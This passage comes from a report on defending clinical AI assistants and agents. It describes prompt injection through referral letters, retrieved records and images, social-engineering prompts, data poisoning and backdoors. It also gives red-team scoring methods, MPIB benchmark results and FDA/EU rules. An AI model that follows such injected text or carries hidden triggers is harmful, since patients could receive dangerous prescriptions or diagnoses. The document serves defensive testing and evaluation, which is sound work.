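| Replace the text of the report | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal patient data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis through a retrieved X-ray record | 50 | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| Change the diagnosis through a text field in the patient's record | 30 | 76.7% | 73.3% |

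The redesign stopped nearly all attacks that directed the agents to do something outside their task. It did very little against false text in the patient's record, because the agents had to read the record and report a diagnosis. Of the 35 attacks that succeeded against the redesign, 32 changed the reported COVID-19 diagnosis.

Permissions matter even for a capable model. The redesign stopped seven tool attacks that had worked before. In six of them, according to the logs, the model was still fooled into trying to use the forbidden tool, but the software blocked it.

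These results are fairly rough, because zero successes in 25 attempts is consistent with a true rate as high as 13%, and the 25 attempts were five scenarios repeated on five models. The redesign also changed several things at once, so the improvement can't be attributed to permissions alone. It did not make the system less useful, since the share of accurate reports rose from 72.5% to 86.5%.

### Hard limits outside the model

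A hard limit is a rule in ordinary code that the model's output can't override. For a renewal system like Utah's, the rule might be

$$\text{send only if}\quad \text{drug}\in L,\quad \text{dose}=\text{last prescribed dose},\quad \text{supply}\in\{30,60,90\}\text{ days}$$

where $L$ is the list of permitted drugs. Nothing in the conversation can add OxyContin to $L$ or triple the dose. But the software must take the last prescribed dose from the pharmacy database. If the model supplies that value from a photograph or a chat, an attacker who fools the model can also get past the rule.

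A newer Utah pilot, in which Nolla Health's AI issues first prescriptions for adults with acne, relies even more heavily on hard limits because there is no earlier doctor's decision to compare the prescriptions with. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the system uses photographs of the face and structured answers to choose only from preapproved treatments. It offers topical treatments but no pills, and excludes severe acne. Someone who altered a photograph might get the wrong cream but could not get an opioid.

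Doctors will approve each prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI will issue prescriptions by itself and a doctor will review them daily. Waiting a day to correct a mistake is easier to justify for an acne cream than for a blood thinner.

### Approval of high-impact actions

Fixed rules can't determine whether stopping warfarin is right for a particular patient, so an agent should need a clinician's approval for that kind of action. It should also need approval for actions that staff can't easily undo, such as sending records outside the hospital, and for changes that affect many patients at once. If staff had to approve every appointment reminder, they would soon click "yes" without reading. Utah's proposals for blood thinners follow this logic by adding checks for the riskier drugs and keeping the routine process for most others.

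The approval screen should show the exact action, with information taken directly from the hospital's systems. For the woman on warfarin, it might list the new order for ibuprofen, the date she last collected warfarin from the pharmacy, and the outside letter that prompted the recommendation. A surgeon who saw these together would have a good chance of stopping the order. If the screen showed only the agent's description, "pain relief per protocol", the surgeon would again be relying on the attacker's words.

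## How to run and score a red-team test

A hospital can test such safeguards by asking people to attack them. This red-team test needs a plan because testers who keep trying will usually find some way to break an assistant, and a single success doesn't show how often an attack works or how badly it could hurt a patient.

### The attacker and the version under test

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an attack success rate as an estimate, like the survival rate in a drug trial. What it estimates depends on what counts as success, which goals the attackers pursue and the conditions they work under. The testers should define all three before they start. The table defines them for the assistant that summarises referral letters.

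| Part of the plan | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker | A clerk at an outside clinic who can edit its letter template |
| Goal | A recommendation of a drug that is dangerous with the patient's existing drugs |
| What the attacker can change | One paragraph of one letter |
| What the attacker knows | What the assistant is for; they can practise on a copy built from public models |
| Attempts | 20 wordings for each of 200 invented patients |
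| Success | The summary recommends the drug without a warning |
| System | The dated versions of the model, developer's instructions, search settings, filters and permissions |

Recording the information in the last row would have prevented much of the argument over whether Mindgard tested the right version of Doctronic. Testers should attack the whole product as clinicians will use it, because a filter or a permission check may stop an attack that works on the model alone.

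### Finding attacks that might work

The team then lists every route into the model's context, including messages, imported notes, retrieved guidelines, images and the results of an agent's own actions. Testing only the chat box would miss an attack hidden in a referral letter.

Clinicians and security testers bring different skills to a red team. For *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*, Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) gathered 80 people at Stanford, with at least one clinical expert and one computer scientist at each table. The clinicians supplied realistic and ethically difficult cases, and the technical participants knew how to phrase prompts that test a model's limits. Participants found that indirect requests worked well for exposing problems. The models tended to object when asked whether to correct a kidney-function estimate for a patient's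 race, a practice that medicine has largely abandoned, but they often complied when told to calculate the estimate that way.

*The PIEE Cycle*, a published red-team procedure for clinical language models, gives examples of social engineering. In one, someone claiming to be an attending surgeon says a patient's diabetes is under control, although her blood test shows otherwise. A security tester without medical training might not think of that attack or notice if it worked.

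Software can try many more variations. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, built a program that can alter a medical exam question in six ways, such as adding a distracting story or a physiologically impossible measurement. The program reads the model's last answer, chooses or combines alterations and tries again, for up to five rounds. They ran it on 100 questions that each model had answered correctly. The median model then got 94% of them wrong, and the most resistant, o4-mini, got 69% wrong.

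Someone has to check that each alteration fits the threat model. The program's most effective technique was to invert the question, for example by asking which treatment is *not* suitable, and it worked 60% of the time on average. Failing on inverted questions is a weakness, but it is outside the threat model if the attacker is a clerk who can edit a referral letter but can't rewrite the surgeon's question. A clinician should also confirm that the original answer is still correct after the alteration.

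The attackers should be free to adapt their attacks, since several of the defences described earlier worked well only against fixed ones. They should log every attempt, including failures.

### Attacked cases and controls

Every attacked case needs a matching case without the attack, because a model may give the answer the attacker wants even when it isn't attacked. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) reports a test of 12 models on 33 cases written by physicians. The models chose the advertised drug 47.6% of the time when they saw a clearly labelled advertisement for it and 35% of the time when they didn't. The advertisement therefore added 12.6 percentage points.

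For the referral letter, a good control would replace the false claim with a harmless paragraph of the same length. Any difference in the results would then come from the false claim, not the extra text. The test also needs plenty of ordinary requests, because an assistant that refuses everything would resist every attack but be useless.

If clinicians take part as users, they can act as their own controls. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, each physician used both the helpful and the harmful version of the assistant, and the share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. Graders should not know which cases were attacked.

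### MPIB, a benchmark for medical prompt injection

Only 1,226 (12.6%) of the 9,697 items in *MPIB* (February 2026) are attacks. The rest are 2,734 ordinary medical questions and 5,737 borderline items, such as questions with a key symptom obscured.

The attacks include 644 direct injections, which add instructions to a question, for instance by claiming urgency or a doctor's authority. The other 582 are indirect injections, which put an altered document among the retrieved ones. The document might cite an invented study, omit a contraindication or slightly raise a dose. The developers kept a tenth of all items for testing, which gave them 67 direct and 64 indirect attacks to run on each of 13 models.

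A judge, itself a language model, grades the harm in each answer from 0 (safe) to 4 (critical or catastrophic). Grade 2 means a moderate error that could mislead, and grade 3 a serious one that could cause harm. If $s_i$ is the grade for attack $i$ and there are $n$ attacks, the clinical harm event rate at threshold $k$ is

$$\text{CHER}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i\ge k]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the grade is at least $k$ and 0 otherwise. The main measure is $\text{CHER}_3$, the rate of severe harm. The benchmark's attack success rate uses the same grades with a threshold of 2.

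The developers tried four defences. One tells the model to prioritise the developer's instructions over retrieved documents. An input guard uses a small language model to remove hostile commands from the user's message, and a context sanitiser does the same for retrieved documents. The fourth combines the guard and the sanitiser. The table shows results for some of the 13 models and for two newer ones, which the developers added in July 2026 and tested less fully.

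| Model | Severe harm, direct: no defence | Severe harm, direct: input guard | Attack success, indirect: no defence | Severe harm, indirect: no defence | Severe harm, indirect: combined defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 62.7% | 50.7% | 40.6% | 0.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.1% | 50.7% | 54.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.7% | 53.7% | 59.4% | 1.6% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.6% | 68.7% | 59.4% | 37.5% | 34.4% |
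| MedGemma-27B | 67.2% | 64.2% | 56.2% | 26.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron-7B | 98.5% | 94.0% | 82.8% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| MMed-Llama-3-8B | 94.0% | 88.1% | 92.2% | 64.1% | 64.1% |

The input guard was usually the best defence against direct attacks, but the rate of severe harm never fell below 50.7%. Some defences made the models perform worse. Stricter instructions raised MedGemma-4B's rate of severe harm under direct attack from 88.1% to 100%. With the combined defence, Meditron-70B wrongly refused 33.6% of ordinary questions, up from 16.0%.

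The benchmark can't separate the effect of the attack route from the effect of the clinical task. Direct attacks appear far more dangerous than indirect ones, but 600 of the 644 direct attacks concern emergency triage, where a wrong answer is likely to be severe, while 548 of the 582 indirect attacks concern guidelines and research evidence. The low rates for indirect attacks therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital worried about drug doses in referral letters.

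### Fewer successful attacks, but no less harm

A defence can stop many mild failures and leave the dangerous ones. When Qwen-2.5-32B received the stricter instructions, successful indirect attacks fell from 38 to 29 out of 64, but severe harms rose from 1 to 2. A hospital that looked only at the attack success rate would have concluded that the defence was a clear improvement.

With MMed-Llama-3-8B, the same defence cut successful indirect attacks from 59 to 53, but severe harms rose from 41 to 46. This increase may not be real, because the scoring software counted at least 27 of the original 41 as severe by default when the judge's output was unreadable.

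An attack can be scored as a success even when the model refuses to answer. The judge classed 52 of GPT-5.5's 64 answers to indirect attacks as refusals and 26 as at least moderately harmful, so at least 14 were both. A refusal can harm a patient who needs an answer, but recommending an overdose is a very different result. A test report should therefore give the number of answers at each grade, with examples.

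### Who grades the answers

Two physicians independently graded 300 of the models' answers. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The benchmark's version also gives partial credit for near misses. The physicians gave the same grade to 90.7% of answers and agreed on whether the harm was severe for 97.3%. Kappa is much lower, presumably because most answers had the same grade, so the physicians would often agree by chance.

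These figures compare the physicians with each other. They don't show how often the automated judge agrees with a physician about a model's answer.

The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B, also had to give its verdicts in a fixed format, and software could read only 72.8% of the 8,515 verdicts. The main results in *MPIB* count every unreadable verdict as severe harm, while other tables leave those verdicts out or, in effect, count them as harmless. Together, the published rates imply the following counts for the 67 direct attacks without a defence.

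| Model | Severe | Less severe or safe | Unreadable | Rate if unreadable = severe | Rate if left out | Rate if unreadable = harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 36 | 21 | 10 | 68.7% | 63.2% | 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23 | 9 | 35 | 86.6% | 71.9% | 34.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 22 | 22 | 23 | 67.2% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Meditron-7B | 7 | 1 | 59 | 98.5% | 87.5% | 10.4% |

Counting unreadable verdicts as severe harms is a cautious rule for testing a single product, but it makes comparisons unreliable. Meditron-7B looks like the most dangerous model in the first table mainly because the judge produced only eight readable verdicts on its answers. The rule can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Without a defence, MedGemma-27B had 17 severe harms from indirect attacks, but 15 of those were unreadable verdicts. The count fell to 6 with the combined defence, possibly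 only because more verdicts were readable.

Changing the judge made an even larger difference. Among readable verdicts on Llama-3.1-70B under direct attack, the main judge found severe harm in 71.9%, a smaller Qwen model in 20.9%, and Mixtral-8x7B in none. The choice of judge can also change how the 13 models rank. For severe harm from indirect attacks, the main judge's ranking correlated at 0.86 with a Llama judge's but at only 0.46 with the smaller Qwen's. The latter correlation is weak enough to be due to chance.

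More detailed grading instructions made every verdict readable, but they also moved the rates by an average of 18.5 percentage points from the main results. The same judge's verdicts can therefore differ considerably when the instructions change.

Red-team scoring is also inconsistent outside medicine. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-team papers and found that 23 did not define harm. They then ran eight automated graders on the same set of answers from Llama-2 and Llama-3. One grader scored Llama-2 as more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), another scored Llama-3 as more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), and a human grader found little difference between the two models.

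The first of those graders missed fake news and fake reviews, while the second flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. All eight agreed on 928 of 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 successes the human identified were among the other 112. High overall agreement can therefore hide poor performance on the cases that matter. The human labels came from one person, so they are only a reference point.

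If a grader recognises a share $t$ of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the safe ones, a true success rate of $\alpha$ will appear on average as

$$\text{measured rate}=t\alpha+f(1-\alpha)$$

as Chouldechova and colleagues show. Suppose attacks on the referral assistant really succeed 2% of the time, and the grader has $t=0.9$ and $f=0.05$. The measured rate will be about 6.7%, and most of the "successes" will be false alarms. If clinicians grade a random sample, the testers can estimate $t$ and $f$ and solve for $\alpha$. They need to do this separately for each model, because a grader may misread one model's style more often than another's.

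Software can grade answers well when the question is narrow. Pan and colleagues report a kappa of 0.952 for agreement between their automated judge and clinicians on whether an answer leaked private data. Their detector for seven kinds of medical falsehood, a harder task, was 81.9% accurate. It would make sense for clinicians to read every answer the software grades as severe, every answer whose verdict is unreadable, and a random sample of the rest.

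### Repeated attempts

An attacker can often try again. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $K$ tries is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each try independently succeeds with probability $p=1\%$, the chance of at least one success is about 63% in 100 tries and 95% in 300. A success rate therefore means little without the number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another. The first attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the second on a single answer.

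Repeating a request can be a strong attack on its own. Chouldechova and colleagues sent Llama 2 7B unaltered requests from a jailbreak study, 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best specialised attack in the jailbreak study had reached 88%, although with a different grader.

The formula doesn't apply if every try gives the same answer. *MPIB* ran its 13 main models at a setting that always picks the most probable next token, so repeating an attack would have added no information. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) argues for repeated samples at an ordinary level of randomness, which is closer to what patients and clinicians encounter.

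An average also doesn't show how the risk is spread across cases. Suppose each of 100 patient records has a 1% chance of producing a dangerous summary on each try. After 100 tries per record, about 63 of the records will have produced at least one. If instead one record always produces a dangerous summary and the other 99 never do, the average per try is still 1%, but more tries won't find another record that fails. Testers should report results for each case, since the two situations need different remedies.

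Grading errors add up over repeated tries, just as successful attacks do. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it will flag 63% of completely safe cases at least once when each case is tried 100 times.

### Small samples

As mentioned earlier, an attack that works in five tries out of five may have a true success rate as low as 48%. That figure comes from setting the chance of five successes to 2.5%, the usual cut-off at each end of a 95% confidence interval:

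$$p^5=0.025\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx 0.48$$

The same method applies when a test finds no severe harms. GPT-5.5 had none in 64 indirect attacks, and solving $(1-p)^{64}=0.025$ gives an upper limit of 5.6%. Its true rate of severe harm on attacks of that kind could be anywhere from zero to about one in 18.

Repeated runs of the same scenario add less information than new scenarios. If a test has $n$ results in groups of $m$ runs, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, it is worth roughly

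$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. Twenty scenarios run ten times each give 200 results, but with $\rho=0.5$ they are worth only about 36. This is why the 12 scenarios in Lee and colleagues' experiment matter more than its 108 dialogues.

A team comparing two versions needs about 435 independent attacks on each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the attack success rate from 10% to 5%. *MPIB* has only 67 direct attacks, so the margin of error for a typical model is about 12 percentage points either way, which is too wide to rank models with similar scores.

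### Attack tests and general safety tests

Many medical tests described as red-teaming or safety evaluations have no attacker, so they measure average risk and not adversarial risk.

NOHARM is a general safety test of this kind. A panel of 29 physicians developed its answer standard for 100 clinical cases. Klaus and MacCarthy (2026), in *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them*, report that the share of answers with the potential for severe harm ranged from 8.9% for GPT-5.5 to 24.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. Those errors occurred without any attempt to cause them, but subtracting 8.9% from GPT-5.5's 62.7% in *MPIB* would not give the effect of an attack, because the cases and the grading differ.

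In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 690 scenarios drawn at random from 1,500 that three clinicians had prepared. The scenarios cover nine areas, including clinical accuracy, privacy and bias. The "adversarial" versions change the wording or the patient's demographic details, leave out context or add conflicting information. These variations occur in ordinary care, so this is largely a general safety test despite its title.

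Average scores ranged from 0.791 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.984 for X-BAI, out of 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored zero on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53. Feier and colleagues argue that the worst answers matter more than the mean, which is right for patient safety. But a minimum score depends on a single answer, so one grading error can change it.

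GPT-5 was also the automated judge, so it graded its own answers as well as the other models'. People reviewed about 10% of the 7,590 answers, including all the high-risk ones, and found that the judge gave too much credit to sympathetic replies that left out a necessary safety step, such as in cases of chest pain or suicidal thoughts. All nine researchers work for John Snow Labs, a health-care AI vendor, and an independent team should repeat the comparison before a hospital relies on the ranking.

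MedGuard's 1,000 expert-verified questions mix the two kinds of test. Some check whether a model can cope with a misspelling or treats patients of different races alike, and others check whether it resists misleading prompts. According to UVA Research News' *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (2026), on 200 of the questions, five medical professionals did better than the four comparison models, notably on fairness and resistance to manipulation. That human baseline is valuable, and most attack experiments lack one.

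Pan and colleagues also tested both ordinary safety and resistance to manipulation. When asked directly, the models leaked private information in 86% of 81 scenarios, which is a failure of ordinary safety. An explicit reminder of privacy law lowered this to 67%. The researchers then disguised the requests that some models had resisted, to test whether those models could be manipulated. A single overall score would hide which problem a developer needs to fix.

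### Fixing and retesting

After a successful attack, the developer should fix the cause and not just block the attack's wording. The testers then repeat the successful attacks, the controls and the ordinary requests, and add new attacks written by people who know what changed. Without the new attacks, a filter that recognises only one sentence could pass the retest.

A model update calls for the same routine. In the experiment by Chang and colleagues, 81 of 376 prompts (21.5%) received an acceptable answer from GPT-3.5 but an inappropriate one from at least one newer version. That figure exaggerates the decline, because each prompt was tested on more than one newer version, and GPT-4 gave fewer inappropriate answers overall than GPT-3.5 (16.5% against 25.8%). Still, a hospital can't assume that an updated model will safely handle a case that the old one did.

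Published test items lose value as developers train on them, deliberately or by accident. Pan and colleagues found that the ranking of models changed substantially between MedQA, a familiar set of exam questions, and HealthBench, a newer set of open-ended questions. They see this as a sign of tuning to particular tests, although the two sets also require different skills. *MPIB* gives anyone who fills in a form immediate access to its items and attack texts. This helps researchers reproduce the results, but developers can also train on the items and texts.

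Training on attacks is a sensible way to improve a model. Ding, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SafeMed-R1*, used red-team stress testing to develop a Chinese medical model and reported that it produced about 3–5% fewer unsafe outputs than its base model under adversarial testing. But the more closely a test resembles the training attacks, the less a buyer can infer from a pass about new ones. An outside tester should keep some cases secret and replace them regularly. Pan and colleagues generate new variations for every run, but they acknowledge that developers could still train against their fixed list of techniques.

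A pass covers only the attacks the team tried. Suppose the referral assistant resists all 20 wordings for all 200 invented patients. If the patients are a fair sample of the relevant cases, the testers can say with 95% confidence that these wordings would succeed for fewer than about 2% of patients. They can't extend that figure to a false laboratory result, a doctored scan or a wording they didn't test.

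## What regulators require today

US and EU law both require medical devices to be secure, but neither sets a maximum attack success rate. The documents that name data poisoning or prompt injection are either advisory or do not yet apply to medical devices. Many language-model assistants are not legally medical devices, so most of these rules don't cover them.

### Software that needs FDA review

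The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate software only if it meets the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices since 1995, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Most of these devices reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

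The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for hospital administration, general wellness, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of certain data. The Act also exempts decision-support software that makes recommendations to a health professional, if the professional can independently review the basis for them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for that exemption.

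The table applies these rules to some typical products. The answer for a real product depends on what its manufacturer intends it to do.

| Product | Probable status in the US | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia detector for X-rays | Device | It analyses medical images |
| Assistant that recommends treatment to a doctor | Exempt if the doctor can check the basis | Decision support for a professional |
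| App that tells patients how to adjust their insulin | Device | The decision-support exemption covers only professionals |
| AI scribe | Probably not a device | It helps with records |
| Agent that books appointments | Not a device | Administration |
| General chatbot that people happen to ask about symptoms | Usually not a device | Its maker does not sell it for a medical purpose |

The assistant that summarises referral letters could be regulated or exempt, depending on what it does. If it only condenses the record, it is probably record software. If it recommends drugs, it needs the decision-support exemption, which depends on the surgeon being able to check the reasons for each recommendation.

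An attacker can exploit that condition by supplying a false basis for a recommendation. In the earlier example, the assistant recommends ibuprofen "per protocol" and can cite the letter that describes the protocol. The software may well meet the condition, because the surgeon can review that basis. The exemption also assumes that doctors who can check a recommendation will do so, which the earlier evidence on automation bias puts in doubt.

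The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's recent changes to its guidance on decision support and wellness products as somewhat deregulatory, so exempt software may become more common.

Sources disagree about whether the FDA has authorised any device based on generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found none as of June 2026, and MedTech Dive wrote in September that no device on the market used the technology in a regulated way. But Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. In UpDoc, a language model talks to the user, but a fixed protocol determines the treatment. The disagreement may therefore be about whether such a hybrid counts as a generative AI device. Either way, the FDA has very little experience reviewing the kind of product that prompt injection affects most.

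### Section 524B

Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the main binding US law on medical device security. It has applied to new submissions since March 2023 and covers "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to a cyber threat.

The FDA interprets the second condition broadly in its current security guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). It treats a device with a USB port as able to connect to the internet, even if the manufacturer never meant it to. Nearly every clinical AI product that counts as a device is therefore likely to be a cyber device too.

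The manufacturer has three main duties:

- It must submit a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the product goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them.
- It must have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure. It must also release patches, on a regular cycle for most known vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones.
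- It must provide a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product.

Section 524B's general wording can cover data poisoning, adversarial examples and prompt injection, though it names none of them. Its specific duties, such as patching, suit ordinary software better. The FDA treats a patch as a change to the device's code that addresses a security risk. If an attacker finds wording that makes a language model follow malicious instructions, there may be no faulty line of code to fix. The manufacturer could add a filter or retrain the model, but neither would remove the weakness completely.

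A bill of materials has a similar limit. If the manufacturer lists models as components, the bill could show that a product relies on a public model that someone has tampered with, but it would not reveal 250 poisoned documents in that model's training data.

The duty to keep related systems secure extends slightly beyond the device itself. If a hospital connects an exempt AI scribe to a device that recommends drug doses, the scribe's maker has no duty under Section 524B, but the device's manufacturer still has to consider what could happen if the scribe sends the device false information.

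### The February 2026 cybersecurity guidance

The security guidance covers all devices with cybersecurity risks, including those that need no FDA review before sale. The current version dates from 3 February 2026. NSF (2026), a testing and certification organisation, found that this version added no new technical requirements and mainly aligned the text with new rules on manufacturers' quality systems.

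The FDA guidance is advisory, so a manufacturer can use another method that satisfies the law. In FDA documents, "should" marks a recommendation. *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026), written by lawyers and published by Bloomberg Government, adds that the guidance does not mandate particular technical measures.

The FDA can treat security as part of a device's safety and effectiveness, so a manufacturer that neglects security risks a failed submission. The FDA gives the example of nursing-station alarm software that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. If the manufacturer's data do not resolve the problem, the agency would probably find that the software is not equivalent to the older product, and the 510(k) submission would fail.

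The main text mentions AI once, to confirm that the security objectives apply to devices that contain it. It does not name data poisoning or prompt injection, but several of its general principles apply well to attacks on AI.

Security risk needs a different assessment method from ordinary safety risk. The FDA argues that nobody can estimate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents, so manufacturers should assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A fault that appears sporadically in normal use might be acceptable as an ordinary software error, but an attacker could learn to trigger it continuously.

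The guidance also recommends a threat model that covers the supply chain and treats the hospital network as hostile. Manufacturers should assume that an attacker can alter, drop or replay data sent over the network. Mirsky and colleagues' interception of CT scans is an example of such an attack.

Devices should check that incoming information comes from a known source and that nobody has changed it on the way. This would help against an altered scan. It would not help against the false referral letter, because the letter really does come from the outside clinic, unchanged, and authentication does not check whether its contents are true.

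A manufacturer could adapt several of the recommended tests to clinical AI. The guidance gives no AI examples, so the last column of the table is an interpretation.

| Recommended test | What it involves | Possible use for clinical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Threat mitigation | Evidence that each safeguard works against the threat model | Attack the filter that screens imported letters |
| Abuse and misuse cases | Deliberately improper use | Add false guidelines and hidden text to invented records |
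| Fuzz testing | Large numbers of malformed or unexpected inputs | Corrupted image files, unusual characters, broken metadata |
| Penetration testing | Skilled testers try to find and exploit weaknesses | A red-team test of the whole product |

Fuzz testing alone would say little about adversarial examples, because random changes to an image do far less damage than deliberate ones.

For penetration tests, the FDA recommends reporting who the testers were, how independent they were of the developers, what they tested, for how long, with which methods, and what they found. If an outside firm did the work, the manufacturer should submit the firm's original report. These details would help a reviewer judge a red-team test of an AI assistant, but the list leaves out the number of attempts and the success rate. Testing should continue after release at intervals that suit the risk, such as yearly.

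The guidance is weakest on model updates. It lists algorithm changes that do not alter the software's architecture or connectivity as unlikely to affect security, so manufacturers can submit much less security documentation for them. That is reasonable for a new formula in a heart monitor. But retraining a language model or replacing it with a newer version may change how the product responds to an attack even if the architecture stays the same, as the earlier comparisons of successive models showed.

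A manufacturer can also get FDA approval for future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes and how the manufacturer will assess them. If the plan includes retraining on new hospital data, poisoned examples could enter the product after the FDA's review. Accuracy tests would probably not reveal a backdoor, so the plan would need separate checks on where the new data came from.

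### The 2025 draft on AI devices, and AAMI CR515

The FDA addressed attacks on AI more directly in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, the FDA asks manufacturers of cyber devices to address the threats of data poisoning, model inversion and stealing, model evasion (attacks with adversarial examples), data leakage, overfitting, model bias and performance drift.

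Overfitting, bias and drift can occur without an attacker, but they belong on the list because someone could also cause or exploit them deliberately. Prompt injection is not on the list, although it might fit under model evasion.

The draft was still not final in October 2026, and the guidance would be advisory even once final. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* gave it second-tier priority. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has now moved it to the top tier for fiscal year 2027, which ends in September. The agency also plans to draft separate guidance on generative AI that year.

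A more detailed list of threats comes from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes technical standards for medical equipment. Its report CR515:2025 covers security risks specific to machine learning. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, it describes 15 types of threat across the life of a model:

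- poisoned data or parameters, including backdoors
- inputs designed to cause a wrong classification
- attacks that extract training data from the model
- changes to the model's output before it reaches the user
- tampered machine-learning libraries and other components from suppliers

These are only five groups of examples, and they do not name prompt injection. The FDA has recognised the report, which lets manufacturers cite it in submissions but does not require them to follow it.

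The draft and the AAMI report already seem to affect how the FDA reviews products. Hogan Lovells describes a dramatic increase in the agency's security questions about AI devices, including questions about data poisoning and control of training data. Some of these questions went to companies whose products have only a USB port. The firm advises manufacturers, so its account is informed, but it gives no counts. Its account suggests that manufacturers may have to address data poisoning even though no binding US rule mentions it.

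The firm also lists recommended protections, such as adversarial training, access controls, input checks and cryptographic hashes of training data. A hash works like the code in a signed scan. It can reveal tampering that happens after the manufacturer has collected the data, but not labels that an insider falsified beforehand.

### The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA document that deals most directly with prompt injection is *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026 that invited comments until 19 October. The paper has no legal force. FDA states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what manufacturers should submit.

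The paper compares evaluating an AI device to training a doctor. The device would first take standard tests of its skills, then have to perform well in increasingly realistic clinical settings, and then undergo monitoring in use. Innolitics lists ten proposed areas for the first stage. One area covers whether a device stays within its proper role, and it includes adversarial prompting, prompt injection, emotional manipulation and long conversations that drift off limits. A device that refuses too many legitimate requests would also fail.

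Several of the proposals match good practice in red-team testing. The tests would cover the finished product as patients or clinicians use it, not just the underlying model. The manufacturer would set the methods and pass criteria in advance. Graders, including any language models, would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. Testers would check that agents need a person's approval before taking irreversible actions.

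The amount of evidence required would depend on what the software does and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Advice on adjusting insulin would need much more evidence than advice on treating poison ivy, which would need little. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA has not attached specific tests to each level of risk. The FDA has also left open which generative AI functions count as devices.

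The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring is good at finding common errors and gradual drift, but it is much less likely to catch a rarely used backdoor.

Many products will rely on a general model from another company. The paper suggests that the model's developer could send the FDA a confidential file on its design, training data and known failures, which device manufacturers could cite. This would give reviewers some information about possible poisoning that a device manufacturer usually can't get. But the file would be voluntary, and the device manufacturer would still have to show that its product was safe.

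### Utah's sandbox

Utah has authorised a clinical use of AI without relying on FDA review. A 2024 state law lets Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sign regulatory sandbox agreements, which allow a company to test a product while the state relaxes some of its own rules. The office's agreement with Doctronic allows an AI system to take part in renewing prescriptions.

The state set conditions on how the system works in place of a device submission, including the limited list of drugs, the unchanged dose, the check against pharmacy records and the three phases of review by doctors. These conditions apply to one company in one state. They are safeguards rather than tests, and none of those described earlier sets a target for resisting attacks.

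A state can waive its own rules but not federal law, so the agreement does not settle whether the FDA could treat the renewal software as a medical device.

### The EU's Medical Device Regulation

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation binds anyone who sells a medical device. It covers software that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. General-purpose software does not become a device just because a hospital uses it.

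In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs to class IIa or higher. A notified body, which is an independent organisation that national authorities have designated to check products, must assess the software before the manufacturer can put the CE mark on it. The EU has no exemption like the American one for decision support that a doctor can review, so a treatment assistant exempt in the US may need an assessment in Europe.

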